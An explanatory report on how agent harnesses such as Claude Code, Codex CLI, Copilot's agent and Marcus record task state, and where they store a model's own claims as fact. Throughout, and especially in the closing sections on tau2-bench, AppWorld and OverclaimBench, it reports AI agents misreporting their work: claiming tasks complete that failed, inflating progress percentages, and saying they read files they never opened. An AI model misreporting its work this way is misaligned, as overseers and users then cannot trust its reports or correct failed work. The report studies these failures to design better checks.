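# Agent harnesses that record what the model says instead of what happened

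## What is an agent harness, and what does it keep track of?

An agent harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot run a program or open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and records the job's progress. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, are both harnesses with a model inside. Engineers also call this software scaffolding, or an orchestrator when it schedules several tasks or agents.

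A harness uses its record to determine what to do next, and in many harnesses parts of that record come from the model's statements about its work. If the model reports that it has created a file and the harness stores the report, the run continues as though the file exists, even if it doesn't.

Definitions of an agent harness differ. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) defines it as everything in an agent except the model, including the file system the agent works in. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it more narrowly as a software layer that mediates between the model and its environment and maintains the state of the task across model calls. This definition excludes the environment, meaning the files, databases, websites and services the agent acts on. The narrower definition suits this report better because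 it distinguishes a database from the harness's record of it.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) requires a harness to have a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's prompt, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Macedo is responding to agents that report successes that never happened. But a cap on the number of steps would satisfy the last requirement, so a system can meet all four and still accept every report of success unchecked.

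### One turn of the loop

The word "turn" has two uses. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, applies it to everything between a user's message and the agent's reply. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* applies it to a single round trip between model and tools, which is the sense used below. A turn runs like this:

1. The harness builds the prompt. In Codex the prompt contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory, and the whole conversation so far.
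2. The model answers, either with a message for the user or with a request for a tool call. A tool is a function that the harness offers, such as "run this shell command", and the request is structured text that names the tool and its arguments. The model executes nothing.
3. The harness runs the tool, unless its permission rules forbid the call.
4. The tool returns a response, and the harness appends it to the conversation. Codex gives the request and the response the same identifier, so that a later reader can match them.
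5. The harness updates the rest of its record. If the call was a request to change the task list, for instance, a status changes.
6. The harness decides whether to go on. If the model asked for a tool, the harness calls the model again. If the model produced only text, the loop ends. A limit on turns or spending can end it sooner.

GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, describes the harness's role in the loop as "purely mechanical" and states that the model decides when to stop.

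Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a request to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then writes that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass, and the loop ends because this message contains no tool call. The test output in the transcript proves that the message is true, but the stopping rule doesn't depend on whether it is. The loop would also have ended if the model had written the same message right after reading the files.

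The model keeps nothing between calls, so its only information about its earlier actions is what the harness puts back into the prompt. Codex resends the full history with each request. When the history grows too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a shorter substitute.

### What the harness stores

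A survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divides the harness into six components, one of which is a store for state and for the files the work produces. In current products that store holds some or all of the following:

- **The transcript**: messages, tool calls and tool responses in order. Copilot's agent writes a log of events to disk. Anthropic's harness can restore a session from its transcript, though after compaction the model sees a summary in place of the older part.
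- **A task list** with statuses and dependencies. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a list on which each task is pending, in progress or completed, and on which no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete.
- **Notes and memory**, usually plain files that the agent edits and the harness loads into later prompts.
- **Locks**, which stop two agents from claiming the same task at the same moment.
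- **Pending jobs**, such as commands running in the background and subagents, which are further model instances to which the main agent has delegated work.

Anthropic now provides its task-tracking tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written task list. A session without the list has no status field that could be wrong, but the final message and any notes still could be.

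Other designers have moved more of the record into the harness. *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent whose harness stores the documents found, the set selected for the answer, the search history, and a record of which claims have been checked against which texts. Each action by the model updates this stored state and returns something for the model to read. The model still chooses what to search for, what to keep and when to stop, but it no longer has to work out from a long transcript what it has already seen.

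### Three sources for one fact

An agent might have three dependent tasks: create a table in a database, import 1,000 rows into it, and publish a report computed from those rows. Suppose the agent creates the table successfully, but the import stops after 600 rows. The harness has three possible sources of information about how the import went.

A *self-report* is any statement by the model about what it did or what is now true, such as "The import is finished." A status field that the model sets through a tool is also a self-report, even though it looks like machine data. In Claude Code, for example, a task becomes "completed" when the model makes a tool call to mark it that way.

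A *tool response* is what the import tool returned when the call ended, for example a success code, a row count or an error.

An *observation* is information that the harness reads from the environment using code the model did not write. Here it could be the table's row count, returned by a query fixed in the harness's code. If the model writes the query and runs it through a shell tool, the count is a tool response instead. It still comes from the database, but the model chose what to count and may have picked the wrong table.

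A single harness can use different sources for different entries. Claude Code reports a message between agents as sent only if the write to the recipient's mailbox file succeeded. It relies on the agent's call to record a task as completed, unless the user has installed their own check.

### Recorded state and actual state

Suppose the model now reports that the import finished, and the harness stores the report. The *recorded state* is what the harness treats as true, and the *actual state* is the condition of the database.

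| Task | Recorded state | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Create the table | Completed | The table exists |
| Import 1,000 rows | Completed | The table holds 600 rows |
| Publish the report | Pending, free to start | No report exists |

The two columns differ in the second row, and this affects the third. The report task can start only because the record shows the import as complete.

Researchers who model agent systems formally also distinguish the orchestrator's record from the world outside it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) assigns plans, dependency graphs, task statuses and completion signals to the orchestrator, and places repositories, databases and outside services in an external scope that neither the orchestrator nor the agents directly control. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when reliance on an AI system is justified, defines one kind of step that changes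 only the orchestrator's state and another, unrecorded, that changes only the world. Either kind can make the record differ from the world. Marking the import as completed doesn't change the database, and if a colleague deletes 50 rows by hand, the record isn't updated.

An agent can also finish work that never gets recorded. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated homes. The agents saw only first-person camera images and had to end each episode with a report, which a program compared with the simulator's hidden state. One score was the share of episodes that ended with the home in the required state, and a stricter score also required a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B scored 40.4% and 39.9% on the first, but 37.1% and 17.4% on the second. InternVL3.5-38B often ran out of steps without filing a report, so a harness that relied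 on its reports would have listed finished work as unfinished.

### What a tool response has to convey

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as four items, (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*). Here *a* is the action the agent dispatches and *r* is the response it gets back. *S* is the true state of the environment before the action, and *S′* is the true state after it. They call a tool atomic if and only if

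*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*),

that is, if the response faithfully encodes the change from the old state to the new one.

The harness has *a* and *r* in its transcript, but it has only a record of *S* and *S′*. When it updates that record from *r* alone, it assumes that *r* describes the change from *S* to *S′*, that its record of *S* was right to begin with, and that nothing else has changed the environment since.

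In the example, *a* is the instruction to import 1,000 rows, *S* is an empty table and *S′* is a table with 600 rows. If *r* reads "600 of 1,000 rows inserted, connection lost", it describes the change, and a harness that parses it can store the right number. If *r* reads "import complete", it describes a change that did not occur. Mansoor and colleagues note that real services do return a success code when only part of an operation has taken effect. If *r* is a timeout error, the table could hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 rows, because the server may have kept importing after the harness stopped waiting.

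Their formula differs from the usual meaning of "atomic" in one of these cases. To a database engineer, an atomic operation takes effect completely or not at all, so an import that stops at 600 rows is not atomic even if the tool returns the correct figure of 600, though that figure is enough for keeping a record.

A self-report adds a step in which the model reads *r* and writes a sentence about it. A harness that stores this sentence relies on *r* to describe the change accurately and on the sentence to describe *r* accurately.

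### The model's error and the harness's error

A harness's record can be accurate even when the model says something false. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports from agent software, describes a case in Codex where the agent said it had verified its work with a browser's developer tools. The user had never granted access to those tools, and the harness's record correctly showed no matching tool call.

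The same thing can happen with the import. Suppose the tool returns "600 of 1,000 rows inserted" but the model writes "import finished". If the harness takes the task's status from the row count, its record is correct and only the model is wrong. If it takes the status from the model, its task list contradicts its own transcript. The model made the first mistake, but the harness already had the row count and could have avoided the wrong entry with a different rule for updating the list. Now suppose the tool returns "import complete" even though only 600 rows were inserted. The model, with no evidence to the contrary, repeats this, so the transcript and the task list agree but are both wrong. Rereading the transcript won't expose the error, so the harness has to check the imported data itself.

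Harnesses also have ordinary software faults. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) generated tests for the harnesses of existing agent systems and found 122 bugs. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69 of those 88. The count includes harness bugs of every kind, so we cannot tell from it how many corrupt a record.

Blame is harder to assign when the harness causes the model's mistake. In *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, Yi and Song (2026) kept the model, task and starting record the same and varied only the harness. They then asked the model to describe the state of the task and forecast how it would develop. The answers differed substantially between harnesses, often when the task's final success or failure didn't reveal the difference. The study used imagined continuations, not live runs. Harnesses can cause such differences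 by giving the model different evidence. For example, one harness shows the model that a command failed, while another blocks the command as risky and reports only the block.

Shortening long outputs can also lead the model to make a false report. Trivedy describes harnesses that keep only the beginning and end of a long tool response in the prompt and move the full text to a file. If the import tool prints a line for every batch and the line showing the failure is in the middle, the model may never read it and may wrongly report that the import finished.

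## Where does a harness take the model's word for what happened?

A false report from the model corrupts the record only when some step in the harness stores it as fact. Current products have at least five such steps: the end of the loop, the task list, the return of a subagent's result, progress figures, and the summaries that replace old messages. Early agents that worked entirely in plain text had a sixth.

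### The end of the loop

The usual advice is to let the model choose when the harness stops calling it. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* tells developers to build a loop that runs until the model indicates that it has fully answered the request.

Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ends each run with a result message that includes a `subtype` field. If the model's last reply contains no tool call, the harness sets this field to `success` and copies the reply into the result. The other values are for runs that were cut off, for example by a turn limit, a spending limit or a failed call to the model. `success` therefore means that the model stopped on its own, but Anthropic's documentation describes it as Claude finishing the task normally, and the sample program prints "Done:" followed by the model's summary. If the model stopped after importing 600 of 1,000 rows, the run would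 still be marked `success`.

Copilot's command-line agent emits `session.idle` whenever its loop ends, and `session.task_complete` only if the model calls a tool to declare the task complete. The second event can include a summary. Of the two, the harness saves only `session.task_complete` to its log on disk, so a program that reads the log later finds the model's claim but no record of `session.idle`. In its documentation, GitHub is careful to describe `session.task_complete` as a best-effort signal that the agent "considers the overall task fulfilled".

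In autopilot mode, where the agent works without a user, the harness prompts the model to declare the task complete. If the loop ends before the model has called the completion tool, the harness inserts a message telling the model that it hasn't marked the task complete and should keep working. The message also tells the model not to call the tool while questions, errors or steps remain. GitHub states that the harness makes no hidden model calls to check completion, and in the documented flow the run ends when the model calls the tool. The harness sends the same reminder whether the model stopped too early or because the task is impossible, and in the second case this may push the model to claim success anyway.

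### Claude Code's shared task list

Agent teams are an experimental feature of Claude Code that users have to switch on. One session, the lead, starts other sessions as teammates, and they share a task list. With the import from the previous section, a run would go like this:

1. The lead creates three tasks (create the table, import the rows, publish the report) and makes each depend on the one before. The harness stores the list in a folder on the user's machine.
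2. A teammate claims the import, and the harness locks it against the others.
3. The teammate works on the import, then calls the `TaskUpdate` tool with the status "completed".
4. The harness stores the status and automatically unblocks the report task.
5. A teammate that has run out of work claims the report task and starts on it.

The harness records the model's self-report as state at step 4. According to Anthropic, it repairs misnamed fields in the call, such as `task_id` where the tool expects `taskId`, before it executes the update. But it doesn't compare the status with the database unless the user has installed a completion hook, a program that runs at this point and can refuse the change.

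The teammate that picks up the report task has little else to rely on. Its context window starts with the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, and it doesn't see the lead's conversation. It could count the rows before publishing, but the list gives it no reason to. The status can also outlast the agent that set it. Anthropic explains that the task folder stays on disk when a session ends, so a resumed session keeps its tasks, but teammates that ran inside the lead's terminal don't come back.

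The opposite error also occurs: teammates sometimes finish a task and fail to mark it as done. The lead can also decide that the team has finished while tasks are still open. This is the same end-of-loop problem, but it can affect the whole team's work.

Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026) describes an August release that removed the task tools from newer models by default. Teammates on those models coordinate by sending each other messages. This ends the automatic unblocking, but a message that the import is finished is still a self-report, and another model now has to interpret it.

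### A subagent's last message

An agent delegates work to a subagent through a tool call. The harness starts a fresh conversation for the subagent, which may read dozens of files and run many commands. When the subagent replies without calling a tool, the harness returns that reply as the result of the original call. Anthropic notes that the parent agent doesn't see the subagent's tool calls.

When a subagent's claim reaches its parent, it looks like a different kind of evidence. In the subagent's own transcript, "All 1,000 rows imported" is a self-report, and it may sit just below a tool response that shows 600. In the parent's transcript, the same sentence is a tool response, stored the same way as the output of a test run. A harness that follows the rule "prefer tool responses to the model's statements" would get the import wrong, because a model wrote the tool response. *The Responsibility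 Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for claims that gain unearned credibility by crossing a tool boundary.

This arrangement is useful because it keeps the parent's context short, adding a summary instead of the subagent's whole transcript. But the harness executed the subagent's tool calls, so it has the responses and could attach some of them to the summary, such as the result of the last test run.

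In agent teams, a teammate that finishes sends its final answer to the lead automatically. If its turn ends on an error from the model's server, the lead instead receives a failure notice with the error text. The harness can detect such an error itself, but otherwise it forwards what the teammate wrote.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents exchange typed values, such as a number or a list, instead of free text. A program can then reject a row count that isn't a number, but the type check doesn't show whether a count of 1,000 is correct.

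### Progress percentages in Marcus

Marcus is an orchestrator that assigns tasks from a project board to coding agents. Each assignment comes with a lease, a claim on the task that expires unless the agent renews it by reporting progress. Marcus' *What Happens When an Agent Reports Task Progress* follows one such report, in which an agent lists its task as 75% complete with the note "API endpoints implemented".

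The claim enters the record in a function called `renew_lease`. In Marcus' *Source code for src.core.assignment_lease*, this function copies the percentage and the note into the lease without looking at the agent's files. The percentage then determines how long the agent may stay silent before Marcus considers giving the task to someone else. With the default settings, any first report earns 300 seconds, including a grace period. From the second report on, the allowance depends on the figure:

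| Reported progress | Time before Marcus considers recovery |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | 300 seconds |
| 25% to 74% | 360 seconds |
| 75% or more | 450 seconds |

An agent that reports 80% progress on a task it has barely begun can stay silent 50% longer before losing the task than one that honestly reports 10%. The developers lengthened the limit for agents reporting the most progress because agents running final tests and builds went silent for 161 to 215 seconds, and under the old 210-second limit, some lost tasks they were completing.

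According to Marcus' documentation, the same percentage also appears as a comment on the board, enters the average that gives the project's overall completion, and changes the forecast finishing date and the agent's performance profile. It can also trigger preparation of dependent tasks. In the documented example, Marcus tells a second agent that the endpoints are 75% complete and suggests that it get its own components ready. Marcus also derives signs of quality from the note and counts specific wording in the agent's favour, so a false note would look better than a true one if it were more detailed.

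Discarding reports can also lead to duplicated work. In one run, described in a code comment, an agent reported 25% progress and then 50%, but Marcus discarded the second report because it arrived after the lease had expired. The next agent saw the outdated 25% figure and rebuilt the work from scratch, which left 341 redundant lines of source code and 506 of tests. The developers then changed `renew_lease` so that a late report can raise the stored percentage but not lower it. As a result, an agent that overstated its progress can't correct the figure once its lease has expired.

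When Marcus reassigns a task, it passes the old agent's percentage and note to the new agent. It also tells the new agent to merge the old agent's branch and read the commit history, which is better evidence of what exists.

The same source file also contains a check that doesn't rely on the model's word. When a lease runs out, Marcus runs `git status` in the agent's working folder to look for unresolved merge conflicts, places where the version-control system couldn't combine two versions of a file. If it finds any, it extends the lease by five minutes, at most twice. The developers' comment says Marcus reads the folder instead of asking the agent so that the agent "cannot lie or forget".

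Marcus also extends a lease whenever the agent uses one of Marcus' own tools. *Assignment Lease System* describes the lease as a proof-of-life record, and a tool call is good evidence that the agent is running, but it doesn't show whether the endpoints exist. Comments in the code mention further model calls that validate the work after an agent reports 100%, so a report of 75% doesn't get that check.

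### Summaries and notes

Once a harness has compacted a conversation, the prompt contains a summary of the earlier tool responses in place of the responses themselves.

Suppose the import tool returned "600 of 1,000 rows inserted, connection lost" early in a session, and the summary reads "ran the customer import". The summary is true but omits the only sign that 400 rows are missing, so the model's final report will probably be wrong. Qi and colleagues give similar examples from debugging, where an early hypothesis about the cause of a fault, or a constraint mentioned twenty steps earlier, disappears from the model's context.

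Claude Code users can reduce the risk of losing test results and error messages when the harness summarises a conversation. Anthropic suggests adding instructions for the summariser to preserve them in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reloads with every request. The summariser is also a model, so it may still leave them out. A hook can also archive the full transcript before the harness shortens it, so that a program or a person can still read the original responses.

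Notes that an agent writes for later use have the same weakness. They can also last longer, because a harness may load them into sessions that never contained the original evidence.

### Invented observations in early agents

Qi and colleagues trace the standard agent loop to ReAct, a method from 2022 in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The first ReAct agents had no structured tool calls. Their prompts contained worked examples with lines labelled "Thought", "Action" and "Observation", and the model continued the text in the same pattern. The harness searched the output for an "Action" line, ran the tool named there, and pasted the result after the next "Observation" label.

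In every example an observation followed the action, so a language model continuing such a text would naturally write one too. If nothing stopped it, it could write its own "Observation" line with a plausible search result, reason from it, and reach a final answer before any tool had run. A harness that kept the whole output then had an invented observation in its transcript, in the same format as the real ones.

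Builders prevented the model from writing the tool's result itself by making the "Observation" label a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. The model's turn then ended where the tool's result belonged. This worked only if the model wrote the label exactly as expected.

Current harnesses write tool responses in separate messages and match them to the calls by identifier. A model can still claim in its reply that a tool returned something, but the harness no longer records a model's text as the tool's response, unless the "tool" is a subagent.

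### Why builders accept the model's reports

The model can report on any task with one sentence or one tool call. Checking the import requires someone to know that a particular table should hold 1,000 rows and to write a query that counts them. The makers of a general-purpose harness can't write such checks in advance because they don't know what their users will ask for. Qi and colleagues oppose leaving control with the model, but they acknowledge that it is attractive because one prompt replaces pages of code and the agent often appears to do well on short tasks.

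Programs cannot test some kinds of work. Anthropic names research and review among the best uses for agent teams, and no query can establish that a reviewer thought hard about the security of a change. The harness could confirm that the reviewer opened the relevant files, but its only evidence of the review's quality is the reviewer's text or another model's opinion of it. Reports also contain information that the environment may not, such as what the agent intended to do next.

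Relying on the model's reports becomes riskier as runs get longer. If each report is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run with 10 reports has a 90% chance of containing no false reports, while a run with 100 has a 37% chance. Qi and colleagues make this argument about all the decisions a model makes in controlling a run, and they conclude that errors accumulate more slowly with a stronger model but still accumulate.

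Their remedy is to put the loop in ordinary code and call the model only for steps that need judgment. To summarise eight web pages, for example, a programmed loop visits each page once, so the harness doesn't need the model to confirm that it covered them all. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, their agent completed 86.8% of tasks in 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much trusting self-reports hurts performance. A programmed loop guarantees only that each step ran. If one of the eight addresses returns an error page, the loop moves on, and the harness needs a separate check to detect the failure.

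### Is it enough that the agent followed the protocol?

Romanchuk and Bondar offer the best defence of harnesses that accept a model's reports. They distinguish a *coordination contract*, which ensures that an agent followed a prescribed procedure and reached a declared end state, from a *verification contract*, which would establish that the output is correct and sufficient. They argue that orchestrators deliberately implement coordination contracts, because managing the order of work is a separate responsibility from judging it.

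One illustration of a coordination contract uses a schematic completion test that doesn't come from any particular product. The test passes if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open in the orchestrator's records, and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. A model could meet all three conditions without doing the work if it updates the task list itself. The double confirmation catches an agent that changes its answer, but an agent that misread the output of a data import, for example, will probably misread it again. Another sketch from the same source accepts any output that contains the text "tests: pass", which a model can write without running a test.

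In Claude Code, a teammate in plan mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before it starts editing, but the harness approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through permission checks.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that problems start when people treat the end of coordination as proof that the work is right. While agents produce changes slowly enough, a human reviewer reads the code and runs the tests, so the orchestrator's "complete" is only a proposal. Once changes arrive faster than anyone can examine them, reviewers approve whatever has passed the automated checks, some of which may rely on the agent's own report. The argument rests on stated assumptions, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

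The distinction is sound, and it justifies storing the claim under an accurate label, as Copilot's agent does with `session.task_complete`. It doesn't justify the automatic unblocking in Claude Code. The report task depends on the import because it needs the rows. When the harness releases the report task based on a status, it acts as if the rows were there, and no reviewer checks the claim before the next action. This is the substitution that Romanchuk and Bondar warn against. Marcus makes a milder version of it when a reported percentage triggers preparation of dependent tasks.

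A vendor could fairly argue that harnesses shouldn't have to verify everything, because no general harness can have a test for what "done" means in every task, and users can add their own checks. Claude Code has a completion hook for this, and Hephaestus' *Validation Agent System Documentation* describes an orchestrator in which users can turn on validator agents for each phase of a project. The argument is weaker as a defence of accepting the model's report by default, because even a harness with no test available could record "reported complete" separately from "confirmed complete" and let the user decide which tasks may start on a report alone.

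Romanchuk and Bondar also doubt that adding verification to the orchestrator would solve the problem they describe, which is that nobody both authorises a decision and understands it. But verification can serve the more modest aim of keeping the record correct. A row count would stop the report task from starting too early, even if nobody understood the import.

### What could replace each report

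In some of these places the harness can observe directly what happened, but in others it can get only partial evidence. In two rows the best replacement includes an original tool response, which can be wrong but hasn't been paraphrased by the model.

| Place | What the harness stores | Who can write it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the loop | A `success` value or completion event, with the model's closing text | The model doing the work | Tests or queries that the harness runs on the finished work |
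| Shared task list | The status "completed", which unblocks dependent tasks | The lead or any teammate with the task tools, or the user | A fixed query for the task's product, such as the table's row count |
| Subagent's result | The final message, stored as a tool response | The subagent | A comparison of the files before and after the subagent ran; for research, only partial evidence such as which files it opened |
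| Progress report | A percentage and a note | The agent that holds the lease | Commits on the agent's branch and the share of required tests that pass, though neither measures progress exactly |
| Summary or notes | A shortened account of earlier work | The summarising model, or the agent for its own notes | Original tool responses copied word for word, and a fresh reading of any file or table the summary mentions |
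| ReAct "Observation" line | Text in the tool's place in the transcript | The harness, or the model if generation ran on | The tool's actual response, in a message that only the harness can write |

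## How often are a model's reports of its own work wrong?

A *false success* is a claim that a task is complete when it isn't. Researchers measure false success by comparing agents' reports with a database, a simulator or the agents' own tool calls, and they usually publish the share of failed tasks that the agents reported as successes. But a harness receives a report of "done" without any record of whether the task failed, so the relevant number is the chance that such a report is false. In the data below, that chance is about 7% for customer-service tasks and about 63% for long file reviews.

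### Reports compared with the final state

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telecom company with a task such as changing a booking. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the environment is in the state the task required. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models reached the required state in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

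The benchmark shows which runs failed but not what the agent claimed, so Advani searched the last message of each failed run for set phrases. He counted "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" as claims of success, and "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed" as signs of an honest failure. He classified a run as a false success if the message contained only phrases claiming success, and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

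| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

Labels taken from wording can be wrong. A human reader agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of 200 sampled runs, though the sample excluded ambiguous ones. The search also doesn't account for which action a message describes. If a customer asks for a new seat and a refund, and the agent changes the seat but forgets the refund, "Your seat has been changed" is true, yet the run counts as a false success because the task failed. The 616 false successes may therefore include accurate statements about part of a task. A harness that recorded such a message as "task done" would still be wrong.

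Advani's second set of runs avoids the wording problem. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music, the agent ends a task by writing `success` or `fail` to a database. Automated tests then check what changed in the apps. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote a status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked `success`. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. The method is still relevant because the model sets the status field, as it does with "completed" in Claude Code's task list.

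The 75.8% covers only two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data. The other two, `react` and `plan_exec`, wrote a status 2,602 times, and it was always `success`. Advani excluded them because a field that never varies can't be a judgment of the work. Storing that status in a harness would record only that the agent had reached its last step. In the two designs that could write either value, `fail` was reliable, as all 454 runs with that status had failed.

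False success made up the largest share of failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks, at 88.2%, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. Advani attributes the pattern to agents declaring easy tasks complete after very little exploration.

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz et al., 2026) found the same overconfidence in a simulated household robot. A language model controlled the robot through tools such as Move-To and Grab, and ended each task by reporting success or failure. The study compared these reports with what happened in the simulator. In the harder of two tasks, the robot had to swap a mug and a cube, which meant first putting one of them down somewhere else. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 306 trials but succeeded in only 75.5% of them, so about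 75 of its reports were false. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of its trials and Qwen3 Coder in 66.2%, and both also reported success more often than they achieved it.

Claude 4 Sonnet completed the swap in all 16 of its trials, so it had no failures to misreport. The researchers ran DeepSeek in a heavily compressed form, which may have made it worse at judging its own work. Some failures in the study were refusals, in which a model treated the task as already done and did not start it even after ten requests.

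### Reports compared with the agent's own tool calls

Many tasks leave no final state that a program could test. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied one such kind of work, the review of a large set of files. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
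- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files)

The prompts also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Eight proprietary models ran in their vendors' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each task's files fit in every proprietary model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain why those models left files unread.

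To find out what an agent had read, a program searched the tool responses for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as touched if it found at least one such line. In 774 runs (67.9%) the agent left at least one file untouched. For each of these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and judged whether the report admitted the gap, didn't mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. This task was easier than Advani's, in which model judges had to detect false success from the transcript and did badly. Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, and all eight agreed for 91.1% of the runs.

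The agents admitted the gap in 152 of the 774 incomplete runs, did not mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of "done" reports that came from incomplete runs, counting every report without an admitted gap as "done".

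| Model | Every file touched | Gap admitted | Gap unmentioned | Complete review falsely claimed | "Done" but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 77% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 58% |
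| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 49% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 52% |
| All (1,140 runs) | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 63% |

Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 either disclosed that its review was incomplete or falsely claimed to have finished it, while Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually failed to mention what it had left undone. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A harness that compared explicit claims with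 its log of tool calls would catch Sonnet's false claim but miss terra's omission.

The 80.4% figure depends on a strict interpretation of reviewing a set of files. A good reviewer could write a one-page brief on a service's main risks by searching for likely trouble spots, without opening every file. By that standard, an agent that doesn't list its unread files has made a small mistake or none. The 409 false claims are false under either interpretation, because those agents said they had read files they had never opened.

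In other respects the measure favors the agents. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Opening a file also doesn't mean checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, some runs restated the faulty step in corrected form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The harness's log would show that the agent had opened the file, but not whether it had checked the argument.

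OverclaimBench is also a stress test. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. Models probably overclaim less often in everyday reviews of a few files.

### What the unread files cost

The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had reached their context, and 1.8% otherwise. Unread material therefore probably accounts for much of the difference between the two groups.

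Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects, 76.8%. Many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to spot, so the figure doesn't show that honest agents are worse reviewers. These agents also reported that files remained, so a harness could send them back to finish, which it can't do when a report omits the gap.

Smyth and colleagues then tested whether subagents help. They ran six Claude and GPT models 1,200 more times, prohibiting subagents in half of the runs and requiring them in the other half.

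| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| "Done" but incomplete (calculated) | 52% | 31% |

They conclude that delegation increases coverage but doesn't make agents more honest. That is right about the runs that stayed incomplete, but a harness can't detect which runs those are. For a harness, the reports became more reliable, because more agents had opened every file. The chance that an agent had left files unread when it reported "done" fell from 52% to 31%.

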